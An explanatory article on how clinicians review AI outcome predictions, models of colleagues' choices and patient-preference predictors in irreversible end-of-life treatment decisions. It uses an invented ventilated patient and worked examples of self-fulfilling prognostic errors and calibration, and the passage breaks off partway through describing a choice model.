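# Human oversight of AI recommendations in irreversible clinical decisions: clinician review, family involvement and consent

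## Irreversible treatment decisions and where AI enters them

An irreversible treatment decision is one whose main effect nobody can undo. Doctors make one when they turn off a ventilator, decide not to try to restart a stopped heart, amputate a leg, or give a sick newborn comfort care instead of an operation. Researchers now build AI systems that bear on these choices. Some estimate whether a patient will survive, and some estimate what other doctors would do or what the patient would have wanted. Language models will also write advice for anyone who asks. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person reviews the output and has the information, time and authority to reject it.

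There is little direct evidence on how people review AI recommendations in real end-of-life decisions. Most studies use invented cases or old records, or examine a related decision, such as whether to call in palliative care (care that aims to relieve suffering in serious illness). Their findings may not apply when someone has to make a real decision about a ventilator.

### One patient and the vocabulary around him

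In an invented case, a 70-year-old man has spent three weeks in intensive care on a ventilator after severe pneumonia. He is getting neither better nor worse. Before the illness, his doctors would have expected him to live another one to five years, and he scored 3 to 4 on the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9. If he survives, they expect another couple of months in intensive care, then moderate lung damage, slight breathlessness from his heart and a need for some help with daily life. His kidneys and gut work, and he does not seem to be suffering badly. He cannot speak. His daughter says he would hate to depend on anyone, but his son thinks he would tolerate a lot.

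The ventilator is a life-sustaining treatment, meaning that doctors expect the patient to die soon without it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) defines withdrawing as stopping such a treatment once it is running, and withholding as not starting or not increasing it. Turning off the man's ventilator would be withdrawing, while deciding today not to give him dialysis if his kidneys fail next week would be withholding. His code status is the recorded decision on whether staff should attempt resuscitation if his heart or breathing stops. A middle course is the time-limited trial, in which the team continues treatment for an agreed period, say a week, with agreed signs of success or failure, and then decides again.

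The patient lacks capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it is needed. He also left no advance directive, a document stating his wishes or naming someone to decide for him. A surrogate therefore has to decide or speak for him (the legal powers of surrogates differ by country). The surrogate's first standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if he could, and a moral claim, that the surrogate ought to choose the same. Where nobody knows his preferences, an American policy statement cited by Sviri and colleagues uses the best interests standard, meaning what is best for him overall, taking his known values into account.

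The daughter and the son both appeal to substituted judgment, but they disagree about what the patient would want. Either could be wrong. In a systematic review that Sviri and colleagues cite, surrogates mispredicted patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

One of the doctors might call further ventilation futile. Futility is disputed because the word covers both a treatment that cannot work and one that cannot bring a benefit worth having. Sviri and colleagues would use "futile" only for the first and "potentially inappropriate" for the second. The ventilator is keeping oxygen in the man's blood, so it is not futile in the first sense. Whether two more months of ventilation are worth the life that might follow is a question of value, which measurements of his lungs cannot settle.

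### Why stopping differs from carrying on

If the team continues treatment by mistake, it can still stop later. A mistaken withdrawal can't be corrected because the man dies, and no one discovers the mistake because his death looks like proof that the doctors were right (a self-fulfilling prophecy).

Withholding treatment usually leaves more room to reconsider than withdrawing it. In a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 309 European intensive care units, Sviri and colleagues found that 53.1% of those from whom doctors withheld some treatment had died by day 30, against 93.1% of those from whom doctors withdrew it. Severity of illness probably accounts for part of that gap, so the figures do not measure the effect of withdrawal itself. Still, nearly half the patients with a withholding decision were alive a month later, which left time for someone to reconsider it.

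Most ethicists and medical bodies see no moral difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it, though doctors find withdrawing harder. Treating the two as equivalent is useful in practice, because a doctor who believed she could never stop a ventilator would have a reason not to start one, and the patient would lose the chance to show whether he could recover.

A British case reported in Fox News' *Hospital broke the law in withdrawing patient's life support over family's objections* shows how fast the chance to reconsider a treatment decision can disappear, though the report doesn't mention AI. A hospital stopped Robert Barnor's dialysis on February 11, 2026, against his family's wishes, and his daughter went to court. The Court of Appeal heard the case on February 23 and sent it back for an urgent hearing. Barnor died on February 27, before any court had decided what was in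 his best interests. The judgment of March 3, which found that the hospital had acted unlawfully, came too late for that hearing.

Continuing treatment when in doubt is not a safe default, because waiting also causes harm, mostly to the patient. When family members of very old patients in 22 intensive care units ranked their values, they put comfort and as little suffering as possible first and preserving life no matter what last. Yet about 30% of those patients received life-prolonging treatment for more than a week, and half of that group died in hospital, according to Sviri and colleagues.

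Waiting can also permanently rule out an option. If the man's leg turned gangrenous, a week's delay might let the infection spread too far for surgery to treat. In such a case both acting and waiting are irreversible, and a reviewer who delays because waiting seems neutral is still choosing one of them.

The asymmetry takes a different shape in each kind of decision:

- **Code status** is only an instruction, and anyone with authority can rewrite it until the moment the heart stops. After that there are minutes. Preferences move, too: in a study of outpatients with advanced heart, lung or kidney disease, more than a third changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation at least once within a year.
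- **Removing a limb or an organ** is permanent, but the patient usually survives to live with the result, and may come to see it differently. Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says in Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. That is an expert's remark in an interview and not a measured rate, but it is a reason for care with a sentence like "I wouldn't want to live without my legs".
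- **Surgery or comfort care for a newborn** arises in necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys the bowel, mostly in very premature babies. Up to half may die around the operation and survivors can have lasting disabilities. A baby has no earlier wishes to reconstruct, so substituted judgment has nothing to work on and best interests has to carry the decision.
- **Organ recovery after death** takes nothing from the patient that he could still use. In one common form, though, death follows a planned withdrawal of life support. The irreversible decision for the patient is then the withdrawal, and good practice settles that before anyone raises donation, so that another person's need for a kidney does not weigh on it.

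The newborn case also offers a glimpse of an error that normally stays hidden, in which a model favours comfort care for a baby who would do well after surgery. Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, ran 40 past cases through two versions of an AI model of doctors' choices. For three babies, both versions favoured comfort care under the researchers' cutoffs, but the surgeons had operated. Two of the three died. The third had normal cognitive development at age two, with minor behavioural difficulties. Had the doctors chosen comfort care, the third baby's record would have looked much like the other two. Three babies are far too few to estimate an error rate, but nobody could have learned even this much from the babies who did not have surgery.

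### Four kinds of AI output

An AI system could put four quite different things in front of the man's doctor. The middle column gives made-up examples.

| Output | What the doctor might read | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | 35% chance of being alive in six months | Records of past patients and what became of them |
| Model of colleagues' choices | 50% of intensivists would continue | Choices that doctors made in invented cases |
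| Predicted patient preference | 70% likely to refuse long-term ventilation | Surveys of other people, or the man's own digital traces |
| Free-text advice | Three paragraphs in favour of a time-limited trial | A language model's training, plus whatever the doctor typed in |

These are easy to confuse because three of them are shown as percentages. A "9%" on the screen might mean that 9% of such patients survive, or that 9% of doctors would continue treatment.

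**Predicting outcomes** is the most developed use of AI in this area, but not as grounds for withdrawing treatment. Intensive care units have used severity scores for decades, and randomised trials have used newer machine-learning models' predictions of death to prompt palliative care. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026), a review of AI in end-of-life care, found comparative evidence only where trials had linked prediction to referral, or early palliative care to better outcomes. No trial therefore supports using a prediction to justify withdrawal. Sviri and colleagues add that survival models built on large groups of patients do not work well in the very old. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not settle the decision. Brendel would read a survival chance below 5% differently after a violent assault on a healthy person than in someone who has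 fought a chronic illness for years and does not want to go through it again.

**Models of colleagues' choices** are at the research stage. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, gave 36 Dutch intensive care doctors 25 invented cases each. For each case, the doctor chose to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight the group gave to factors such as age, frailty and expected disability, and built a web tool that shows what share of colleagues would make each choice. They report no use with patients. Verhoeven and colleagues have compared the newborn model's output with past cases and plan a prospective study.

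The published weights allow a rough calculation for the man in the running case. If the son's view is entered, that future disability is "possibly acceptable", about 50% of the doctors would continue, 36% would choose the trial and 14% would withdraw. With the daughter's view, "most likely unacceptable", the shares become 9%, 25% and 66%. This calculation is not in the paper, and the authors warn that the model simplifies some of its factors. Still, the difference is large and comes from the point the two children dispute, so a doctor who fills in the form before talking to both of them has largely decided the result.

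**Patient preference predictors**, which estimate the treatment a patient without capacity would have chosen, remain a proposal. The idea goes back to 2007, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal version to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted large surveys linking people's age, religion, education and other traits to the treatments they say they would accept. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, distinguishes this survey-based version from the newer personalised one, a language model fine-tuned on one patient's digital footprint. The ethics committee of the Italian intensive care society rejected, in its current form, a related plan to reconstruct patients' wishes from recorded consultations and online traces (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes*).

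Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that, according to experts, no hospital had deployed an "AI surrogate". One researcher was taking first steps towards a pilot at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. Harborview already uses other forms of AI, and KIRO 7's *Smart Medicine, Real People* describes rooms there with AI-linked sensors and cameras.

**Free-text advice** is harder to place because the same language model can do clerical work and give an opinion on a dying patient. Language models have entered clinical practice in palliative care, according to Mora-Delgado and colleagues, and Washington hospitals use AI to write charts. Advice on the irreversible decision itself is still a subject of research. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues investigate recommendations for surrogates and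 proxies, and *AI-Driven Clinical Guidance in Necrotizing Enterocolitis* (2025) tests language models against European standards for newborn care. But doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without a formal rollout, so the absence of one is weak evidence of how often they do. One known hazard is fabrication. Mora-Delgado and colleagues cite a system that finds passages about patients' wishes in medical records with high sensitivity but makes things up at a low rate, and a single invented statement about a patient's wishes could determine the treatment decision.

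### Tools that only bring the conversation forward

Some systems use the same predictions and leave every option open. In a cluster-randomised trial (one that assigns groups of patients, not individuals, to the tool or to usual care), an AI tool raised the rate of palliative care consultations by 44% (95% confidence interval 11% to 92%). Mora-Delgado and colleagues report that patients in the tool's group also had fewer readmissions at 60 and 90 days. Northeastern University (2026) describes research on language models that hold a "serious illness conversation" with emergency patients about goals and end-of-life wishes, while the patients can still answer.

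A false alarm from such a tool leads to an unneeded consultation and perhaps a few hours of distress. But if a model wrongly predicts death or severe disability for someone who would have recovered with treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment because of it, the patient may die. So a good trial result for a prompting tool is no evidence that the same model is safe to use as a reason for withdrawing treatment. A prompting tool is useful earlier, when the patient can still say what he wants. If one had led someone to ask the man about ventilators last spring, his children would have known his answer.

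### The order of review

Nobody asked him, though, and his doctor now has one or more of these outputs on her screen. Her work runs roughly in this order:

1. She tests the predicted outcome: whether it holds for patients like him, and how often the model forecasts death for people who would have lived.
2. If she has a model of colleagues' choices, she finds out whose choices went into it and what the percentage can and cannot tell her.
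3. She reaches her own view of the recommendation, and guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.
4. She establishes who has the legal power to decide, and what happens if the daughter and the son cannot agree.
5. She gathers the evidence of what he would have wanted, and decides whether a preference predictor could add anything to it.
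6. She meets the family, explains the options and any part that AI played, and obtains and records consent where the decision requires it.
7. With the hospital, she makes sure that the review meets the legal duties on human oversight.
8. Later, the hospital audits a run of such cases, including how often a reviewer rejected an output and what then happened to the patient.

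## Judging whether a predicted outcome can support the decision

The screen shows a 35% chance that the man will be alive in six months. Before his doctor uses that figure in the decision, she needs to know what it measures, which patients it was based on and whether the model was accurate at another hospital. She would ask much the same about a new blood test. Life support adds the problem of the self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, patients who would have survived die, and the model can pass every ordinary check because their deaths are counted as correct predictions.

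### What the model predicted, and for which patients

"Alive in six months" could mean that the patient is living at home with slight breathlessness or that he has never left hospital. His son and daughter disagree about the states in between, so a survival figure can't settle their argument.

Some models instead predict a "poor outcome", a term that studies define differently. After cardiac arrest, researchers often grade recovery on the Cerebral Performance Category scale, where category 3 means conscious but dependent on other people. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, counted category 3 at hospital discharge as a good outcome because most patients keep improving for months. Many other studies count it as a poor outcome at 90 or 180 days. A patient who wakes and knows his children but needs help to dress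 could therefore be recorded as having either outcome, depending on the dataset. A model trained on data that use the stricter definition will predict a "poor outcome" for him, which his family may take to mean that he won't wake up.

When the outcome is measured matters as much. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), its guideline on care after cardiac arrest, criticises studies that measure outcome at discharge, since recovery usually peaks three to six months after the arrest. Recovery from a head injury takes longer. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a Pittsburgh hospital system's account of its own research, reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury had regained at least partial independence by two years. A model that measures outcome at six months would class some of these patients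 as having poor outcomes.

Next the doctor compares her patient with the people in the training data. He has been on a ventilator for three weeks. A model trained on data from patients' first day in intensive care describes a different group, because many of those patients had died or gone home by week three. Diagnosis also matters. Elmer and colleagues left out cardiac arrests caused by trauma or brain disease because doctors predict recovery so differently in those patients.

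She should also ask how the patients in the data died. According to *Burying our mistakes*, an article on uncertainty after severe brain injury, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a study of head injuries at two Dutch trauma centres, about seven in ten of the 170 hospital deaths came after treatment was withdrawn. A model trained on such records learns partly which patients die of the injury and partly which patients doctors stop treating, and its predicted risk of death combines the two.

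### Whether the probabilities hold up

A model tends to perform best in the setting where it was developed. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, point out that most data for training medical AI comes from American clinical settings and is in English. They suggest that developers may need to train tools on local data and test them locally. The doctor therefore wants the model's results for patients whose data the developers never used, at a hospital that admits patients, treats them and withdraws treatment roughly as hers does.

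Those results should cover two properties. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered as a better prospect than one who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If the model gave 200 patients a 35% chance of being alive in six months, about 70 of them should be alive. If 100 are, its estimates are far too low, however well it ranks the patients. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the man's 35% would become 17.5%.

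In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) write that calibration matters most for a decision about one patient, and that researchers report it much less often than discrimination. In their PALLI-AI checklist, Mora-Delgado and colleagues ask developers to report calibration for the population in which a hospital will use the tool, and across different courses of illness. They also prefer a range, or a best, worst and most likely case, to a single number.

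Even when a model is well calibrated, an individual patient's outcome can remain uncertain. In the Pittsburgh research, some patients rated high-risk by IMPACT, a standard head-injury model, later lived independently. That alone doesn't prove the model wrong, because one in ten patients given a 90% risk should do well. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, told UPMC that such models were "never designed to make individual patient decisions".

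An overall result can also conceal errors that cancel out. A model might be ten points too pessimistic about disabled patients and slightly too optimistic about everyone else, and look perfectly calibrated on average. So the doctor should ask for separate results by age, disability and ethnic group. There are at least three ways for a model to go wrong here:

- **Past undertreatment.** If a group used to receive worse care, its members did worse, and an accurate model will predict that they'll do worse again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that doctors who then withhold an effective treatment on the strength of that prediction repeat the original harm.
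- **Faulty measurements.** The American guideline warns that pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, can miss dangerously low oxygen in people with darker skin. A model that takes in those readings takes in the error.
- **Unequal withdrawal.** If doctors stop treatment sooner in old or disabled patients, age and disability will look like stronger causes of death than they are.

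Hospitals may not have the data needed to check for these faults. Elmer and colleagues could not analyse race or ethnicity, because the health records didn't capture them reliably.

### How a model can appear never to err

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 400 would recover if treatment continued. A model that predicts poor outcomes flags half of the 600 who would not recover and 2% of the 400 who would.

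| | Would recover if treated | Would not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 300 | 308 |
| Not flagged | 392 | 300 | 692 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the 308 flagged patients, 8 (2.6%) would have recovered. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from all 308, and all of them die, including those 8. When the hospital later checks the model, it finds 392 survivors, none of them flagged, and 308 flagged patients, all dead. It therefore measures a false prediction rate of zero, although the true rate among people who could recover is 2% (8 of 400).

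The error doesn't show in the hospital's other statistics. The AUC would be 0.74 if everyone received treatment, but it is 0.753 after the withdrawals. The model seems slightly better because withdrawing treatment killed the patients it had wrongly predicted would die.

The rule of three should be a safeguard when a model's record shows no errors. If no errors occur in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So if a model made no false predictions among 100 patients who recovered, its true error rate for such patients could still be about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 recovered patients with no false predictions. For a subgroup of 30, such as recovered patients over 85, a perfect record is compatible with an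 error rate of about 10%.

But the rule assumes that an error would show up if it happened. The invented hospital has 392 recovered patients and no errors, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.8%, well below the true 2%. More patients of the same kind would only make the hospital more confident in an estimate that is too low.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show mathematically when a model can predict accurately and still harm patients once it guides treatment. They compare a hospital that treats everyone with the same hospital after it begins to reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. If treatment helps everyone at least a little, the patients who lose it do worse, while the model's AUC stays the same or rises. Their example is an imagined cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, because those patients live longest. Fast-growing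 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped most, and the model's AUC doesn't fall. High accuracy in older data, including data from other hospitals, doesn't rule out this harm.

They also show that if a model's probabilities match the observed rates both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. Suppose the model in the invented hospital had correctly predicted that 2.6% of flagged patients would recover. After the withdrawals none do, so the model now looks slightly too optimistic, and a developer who "corrects" it with the new data will set the figure to zero.

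The proofs assume a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real intensive care units, by contrast, already withdraw treatment from some patients. The proofs therefore don't establish how often harm occurs in practice, but they show that a developer's claim that accuracy "held up after deployment" is no evidence of safety.

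Retraining can make a model's error persist. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. People who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below this threshold, so they stop getting ECMO and their survival gets worse. Nobody would then find out if the technology improved enough to save them.

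A prediction can also bring about a death without anyone citing it as the reason for withdrawing treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes one way this can happen. A doctor tells the family what to expect, the family considers the patient's wishes with that in mind, and what they then tell the doctor reflects the prediction. Treatment can also become less intensive without anyone formally withdrawing it. *Burying our mistakes* notes that patients whose doctors expect a poor outcome may never get brain surgery or monitoring of the pressure inside the skull.

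Prince and colleagues suggest that an AI tool should at least predict more accurately than clinicians do now, and they cite research showing that clinicians' predictions near the end of life are often wrong. This is a sensible minimum, but old records can't show whether a model meets it. If a doctor predicted death and stopped the ventilator, and the patient then died, her prediction looks correct in the records. A model's prediction of recovery for the same patient looks wrong, even if he would have recovered had ventilation continued. The comparison therefore favours models whose predictions are as pessimistic as the doctors' were.

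### How many patients might have recovered

Researchers have tried two ways of estimating how many patients would have recovered, a number nobody can count directly. Neither approach tested an AI model.

One way to judge a predicted outcome is to find similar patients whose treatment continued. Sanders and colleagues did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2024), using data from TRACK-TBI, an American study of traumatic brain injury. The data covered 1,392 intensive care patients in 18 trauma centres, according to Mass General Brigham's press release, *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal of Life* (2024). The researchers used personal and injury characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of having treatment withdrawn. They then paired patients who died after withdrawal with patients who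 had a similar probability but stayed on treatment.

They could match 80 of the 90 patients who died after withdrawal. Of the 56 matched patients they followed to six months, 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors had recovered at least partial independence. If that percentage is of the 25 known survivors, at least eight people did, or about one in seven of those followed. The figure in the press release is more than 40%, which would mean at least eleven. Among the patients whose doctors had been most likely to withdraw treatment, nobody had reached partial independence by six months, but some had by twelve.

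The method's weakness is that doctors see things a dataset doesn't record. Two patients may match on age, scans and injury scores, but if one has begun to stir, that patient is more likely to stay on treatment. The comparison with matched survivors may therefore overstate how likely the patients who died were to recover. The numbers are also small, and according to the press release, the findings don't apply to brain death.

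The Pittsburgh study used a similar matching method at one centre and followed patients for two years. NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026) reports that the study included more than 500 people and that over a third of patients with severe injuries could regain partial independence if care continued. UPMC's account applies "more than a third" only to patients who had survived to three months and were fully dependent at that point. The figure therefore doesn't tell a family deciding on day three their relative's chance of recovery.

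The second approach is to ask experts what would have happened. Elmer and colleagues had records of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,431 had an uncertain outcome: 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest. The researchers included the second group because doctors might have held back some treatments from those patients too. Groups of three or four experts from a panel of 38 studied each case by video, and each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

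| Chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All experts put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The paper leads with the 63.8%, which is the most generous reading of the results because it required only one of the three or four experts to think there was a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate across all cases was below 1%. The paper doesn't calculate a lower bound, but one can be derived from the right-hand column. If each patient is assigned the lowest chance on which all the experts agreed, the expected number of recoveries is about six in 1,431. The real number could be much higher, because this calculation ignores every case in which the experts disagreed, and in nearly half of all cases they disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

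The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment, so they too had rarely seen their pessimistic predictions tested. They did well on 30 hidden cases of patients who had recovered, giving a median estimate above 50%. This shows that they can recognise a patient with good prospects, but withdrawal depends on estimates such as "under 1%", and the result doesn't show whether those are right.

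*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, by contrast, describes a hospital that combined several tests and usually watched patients for at least seven days. Some patients stayed on treatment despite poor findings, and the researchers found no unexpected late recovery in long-term follow-up. This is the right kind of evidence because continuing treatment made it possible to detect a wrong prediction. How reassuring it is depends on the number of such patients. By the rule of three, no recoveries among 30 patients would still be compatible with a recovery rate of 10%.

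These studies make it hard to believe that wrongful withdrawal never happens, and the risk looks greatest when doctors decide early. They don't establish how often it happens or whether a given withdrawal was right.

### What the resuscitation guidelines require

Doctors who treat coma after cardiac arrest have faced this problem for years, and their guidelines are the nearest thing to an agreed standard for predicting a poor outcome. The *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) set out a procedure that Resuscitation Council UK summarises. The doctor waits until at least 72 hours after the heart has restarted, and rules out sedatives and other drugs as the reason the patient isn't responding. She may then call a poor outcome likely if the patient is still unconscious and at least two of these six signs are present:

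- no pupil and corneal reflexes at 72 hours or later
- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical stimulation of a nerve, on both sides
- a "highly malignant" pattern on the EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity, after 24 hours
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, at 48 or 72 hours
- prolonged muscle jerking (status myoclonus) within 72 hours
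- widespread damage from lack of oxygen on a brain scan

Under the American guideline, doctors should also use several kinds of test and never base a conclusion on a single finding. But the 72 hours start later, once the patient is back at normal temperature and off sedation. For a patient who was cooled, this period usually ends at least five days after the heart restarted. If the test results conflict, the doctor can keep watching and test again. The guideline allows earlier decisions in some situations, such as when brain damage is catastrophic or the patient's wishes call for it.

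Elmer and colleagues' data show why the wait matters. Half of the patients who recovered had woken by 47 hours, but a quarter took longer than 91 hours. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis had taken place by 37 hours. Some patients wake even after the European minimum wait of 72 hours, which is one reason to require signs that agree as well as a delay.

The procedure rightly leaves some patients unclassified. According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review of how the tests perform over time, the European method puts 50–60% of patients in the "poor outcome very likely" group. Adding the newer signs of a good outcome leaves perhaps 20–30% of patients with an uncertain prognosis. A model that gives every patient a percentage has no "uncertain" category unless its designers build one in.

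The self-fulfilling prophecy also affects the guidelines. The American guideline acknowledges this problem in many of the studies behind its recommendations. Some of those studies report that a test never wrongly predicted a poor outcome, which the invented hospital would also have reported.

The British summary doesn't mention AI, and none of the six European signs is an AI score. A diagram from the American Heart Association (2025) likewise uses clinical examination, blood markers, brain imaging and electrical tests. A doctor who follows the European procedure therefore can't count a model's output as one of her two signs. She also shouldn't count it as independent confirmation if the model used the same EEG or blood test that she has already considered, because that would count the same evidence twice.

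Researchers are nonetheless building models to predict outcomes early after resuscitation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, describes AI as increasingly central to predicting recovery and deciding how intensively to treat. *Artificial intelligence applied to post-resuscitation ECGs for early prognostication* (Gentile, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies deep neural networks to heart tracings. Early prediction is useful for planning care, but it is a drawback when deciding whether to withdraw treatment because signals from the first minutes are unstable. According to the American guideline, tracings from the first eight minutes after the heart restarts give more false alarms for a heart attack than later ones. An early score could prompt closer monitoring or a transfer to a specialist centre, but the doctor would still have to wait before using it to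 predict a poor outcome.

Training data can also be wrong about whether a patient is conscious. Some patients who show no response at the bedside are conscious but can't move to show it, a state doctors call cognitive-motor dissociation. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patients they classed as unresponsive at discharge may have been in this state, and that others may have woken later. A model trained only on bedside examinations will learn to classify these people as unconscious, and testing it against the same labels won't reveal the mistake.

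The coma guidelines don't give a threshold for the man with pneumonia, but their cautious approach of waiting until drugs have cleared and looking for several independent signs still applies. In its summary, Resuscitation Council UK also tells doctors to discuss prognosis separately from withdrawing treatment, and the discussion about withdrawal has to cover the patient's other illnesses and his preferences.

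### Whether discounting the affected records works

Prince and colleagues suggest that when models learn from their own effects, developers could give less statistical weight to any outcome an earlier decision influenced, such as a death after treatment is withdrawn. They don't test the idea, and they claim only that it might partly reduce the problem, leaving AI predictions no more self-fulfilling than doctors' own. The 1,000 invented patients are enough for a first test.

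In the original version, doctors withdrew treatment from all 308 flagged patients. Giving those deaths half weight or removing them altogether doesn't help at all, because none of the 392 survivors were flagged. The 8 patients who could have shown the error are dead, and changing the weight of their records can't reveal what would have happened if their treatment had continued.

Now suppose doctors had kept treating a randomly chosen quarter of the flagged patients, 77 people, and 2 of them recovered. If the hospital counts every death after withdrawal as a true poor outcome, it calculates a recovery rate of 2 in 308, or 0.6%. Excluding the patients whose treatment was withdrawn gives the correct rate of 2 in 77, or 2.6%. Counting them at half weight gives 1.0%, which only partly corrects the error.

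Even then, the false prediction rate is still wrong. The records contain 394 people who recovered, 2 of whom were flagged, which gives a rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 2%. Discounting deaths can't fix this because the records are missing recoveries. The developer would have to count each of the 77 flagged patients who continued treatment as four, to stand in for the flagged patients whose treatment stopped. That brings the flagged recoveries back to 8 and the rate back to 2%.

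All of this assumes that chance decided who stayed on treatment, but in a real hospital, doctors continue when they see slight improvement or when a family insists. If all 8 potential survivors were among the 77, 10% of flagged patients would appear to recover in the corrected data, four times the true figure. Elmer and colleagues make a related objection to leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn. They argue that the remaining patients no longer represent everyone, and that a doctor can't know in advance which group a new patient will belong to.

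The developer also has to know which outcomes a decision influenced. The notes usually record a formal withdrawal, but they may not show that a surgeon decided not to operate because the forecast looked bleak. Prince and colleagues suggest using large datasets to identify decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or patients who received treatment even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. The second group is more useful, because doctors who decide without AI may still act on their own pessimism.

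Another method is to assume the best about every uncertain death, but in Elmer and colleagues' data this raises the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful. Expert estimates would narrow it, but the experts disagree. Some researchers use data from places where law or custom prevents withdrawal of life support, though doctors there may still treat a patient less intensively if they expect him to die.

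Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some caregivers get the model, as the best test. Such a trial would measure the effect of using the model, which accuracy studies can't. But an error as small as the one in the example would be hard to detect. If one arm kept treating everyone and the other withdrew treatment from every flagged patient, recovery would fall from 40% to 39.2%. By the standard formula, a trial would need nearly 60,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of finding that difference, and more to allow for clustering.

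The most informative evidence therefore comes from flagged patients who stayed on treatment long enough for a recovery to show, but it is also the hardest to collect. If none of 300 such patients recovered, the upper limit on the recovery rate would be about 1%. The man's 35% is far from a prediction of certain death, and it may help his doctor choose the length of a time-limited trial. If the screen had shown 2%, she would need to ask the developer how many patients with that score had stayed on treatment and how many of those had lived.

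## Using a model of what other doctors would decide

The man's doctor may also see a screen showing what share of her colleagues would keep treating him. The Amsterdam system built by Thoral and colleagues calculates such shares for adults already on life support. The researchers built it entirely from doctors' answers about invented patients, so deaths after withdrawal of treatment can't distort its data directly, though they may have shaped what the doctors believe. Because it contains no patient records, the system also has no information about whether the man will live.

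### How the researchers found the weights

Economists call the method a discrete choice experiment. Researchers show people made-up cases that differ in several features at once, ask them to choose, and work out from the choices how much each feature counted. They usually use it to forecast what consumers or patients will choose. In *BAIT*, ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021) turned it into a support tool for doctors. They argue that experts find it very hard to explain their moral decisions, so inferring their reasons from their choices works better than asking them for rules.

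Six intensive care doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals, Amsterdam UMC and OLVG, helped choose which features to include. In a pilot, 23 doctors read a short narrative about each patient. They found it less useful than a plain form, so the final version dropped the narrative and listed twelve entries. The researchers then invited 75 doctors, and 36 finished, of whom 26 were specialists and 10 were fellows (doctors training in intensive care). Each chose between continuing treatment, a one-week trial and withdrawal for 25 invented patients, giving 900 decisions in total.

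The twelve entries allow 124,416 combinations, including implausible ones that the researchers removed. Almost any real patient will therefore have a combination that no participant judged, so the percentage on the screen is a model's estimate, not a count of votes.

The model is a multinomial logit, a standard regression for choices among three or more options. Each entry has levels numbered from 0. The model multiplies the level by a weight and adds up the results, once to get a score for continuing (C) and once for the trial (T). Withdrawal has a fixed score of 0. The scores then become shares:

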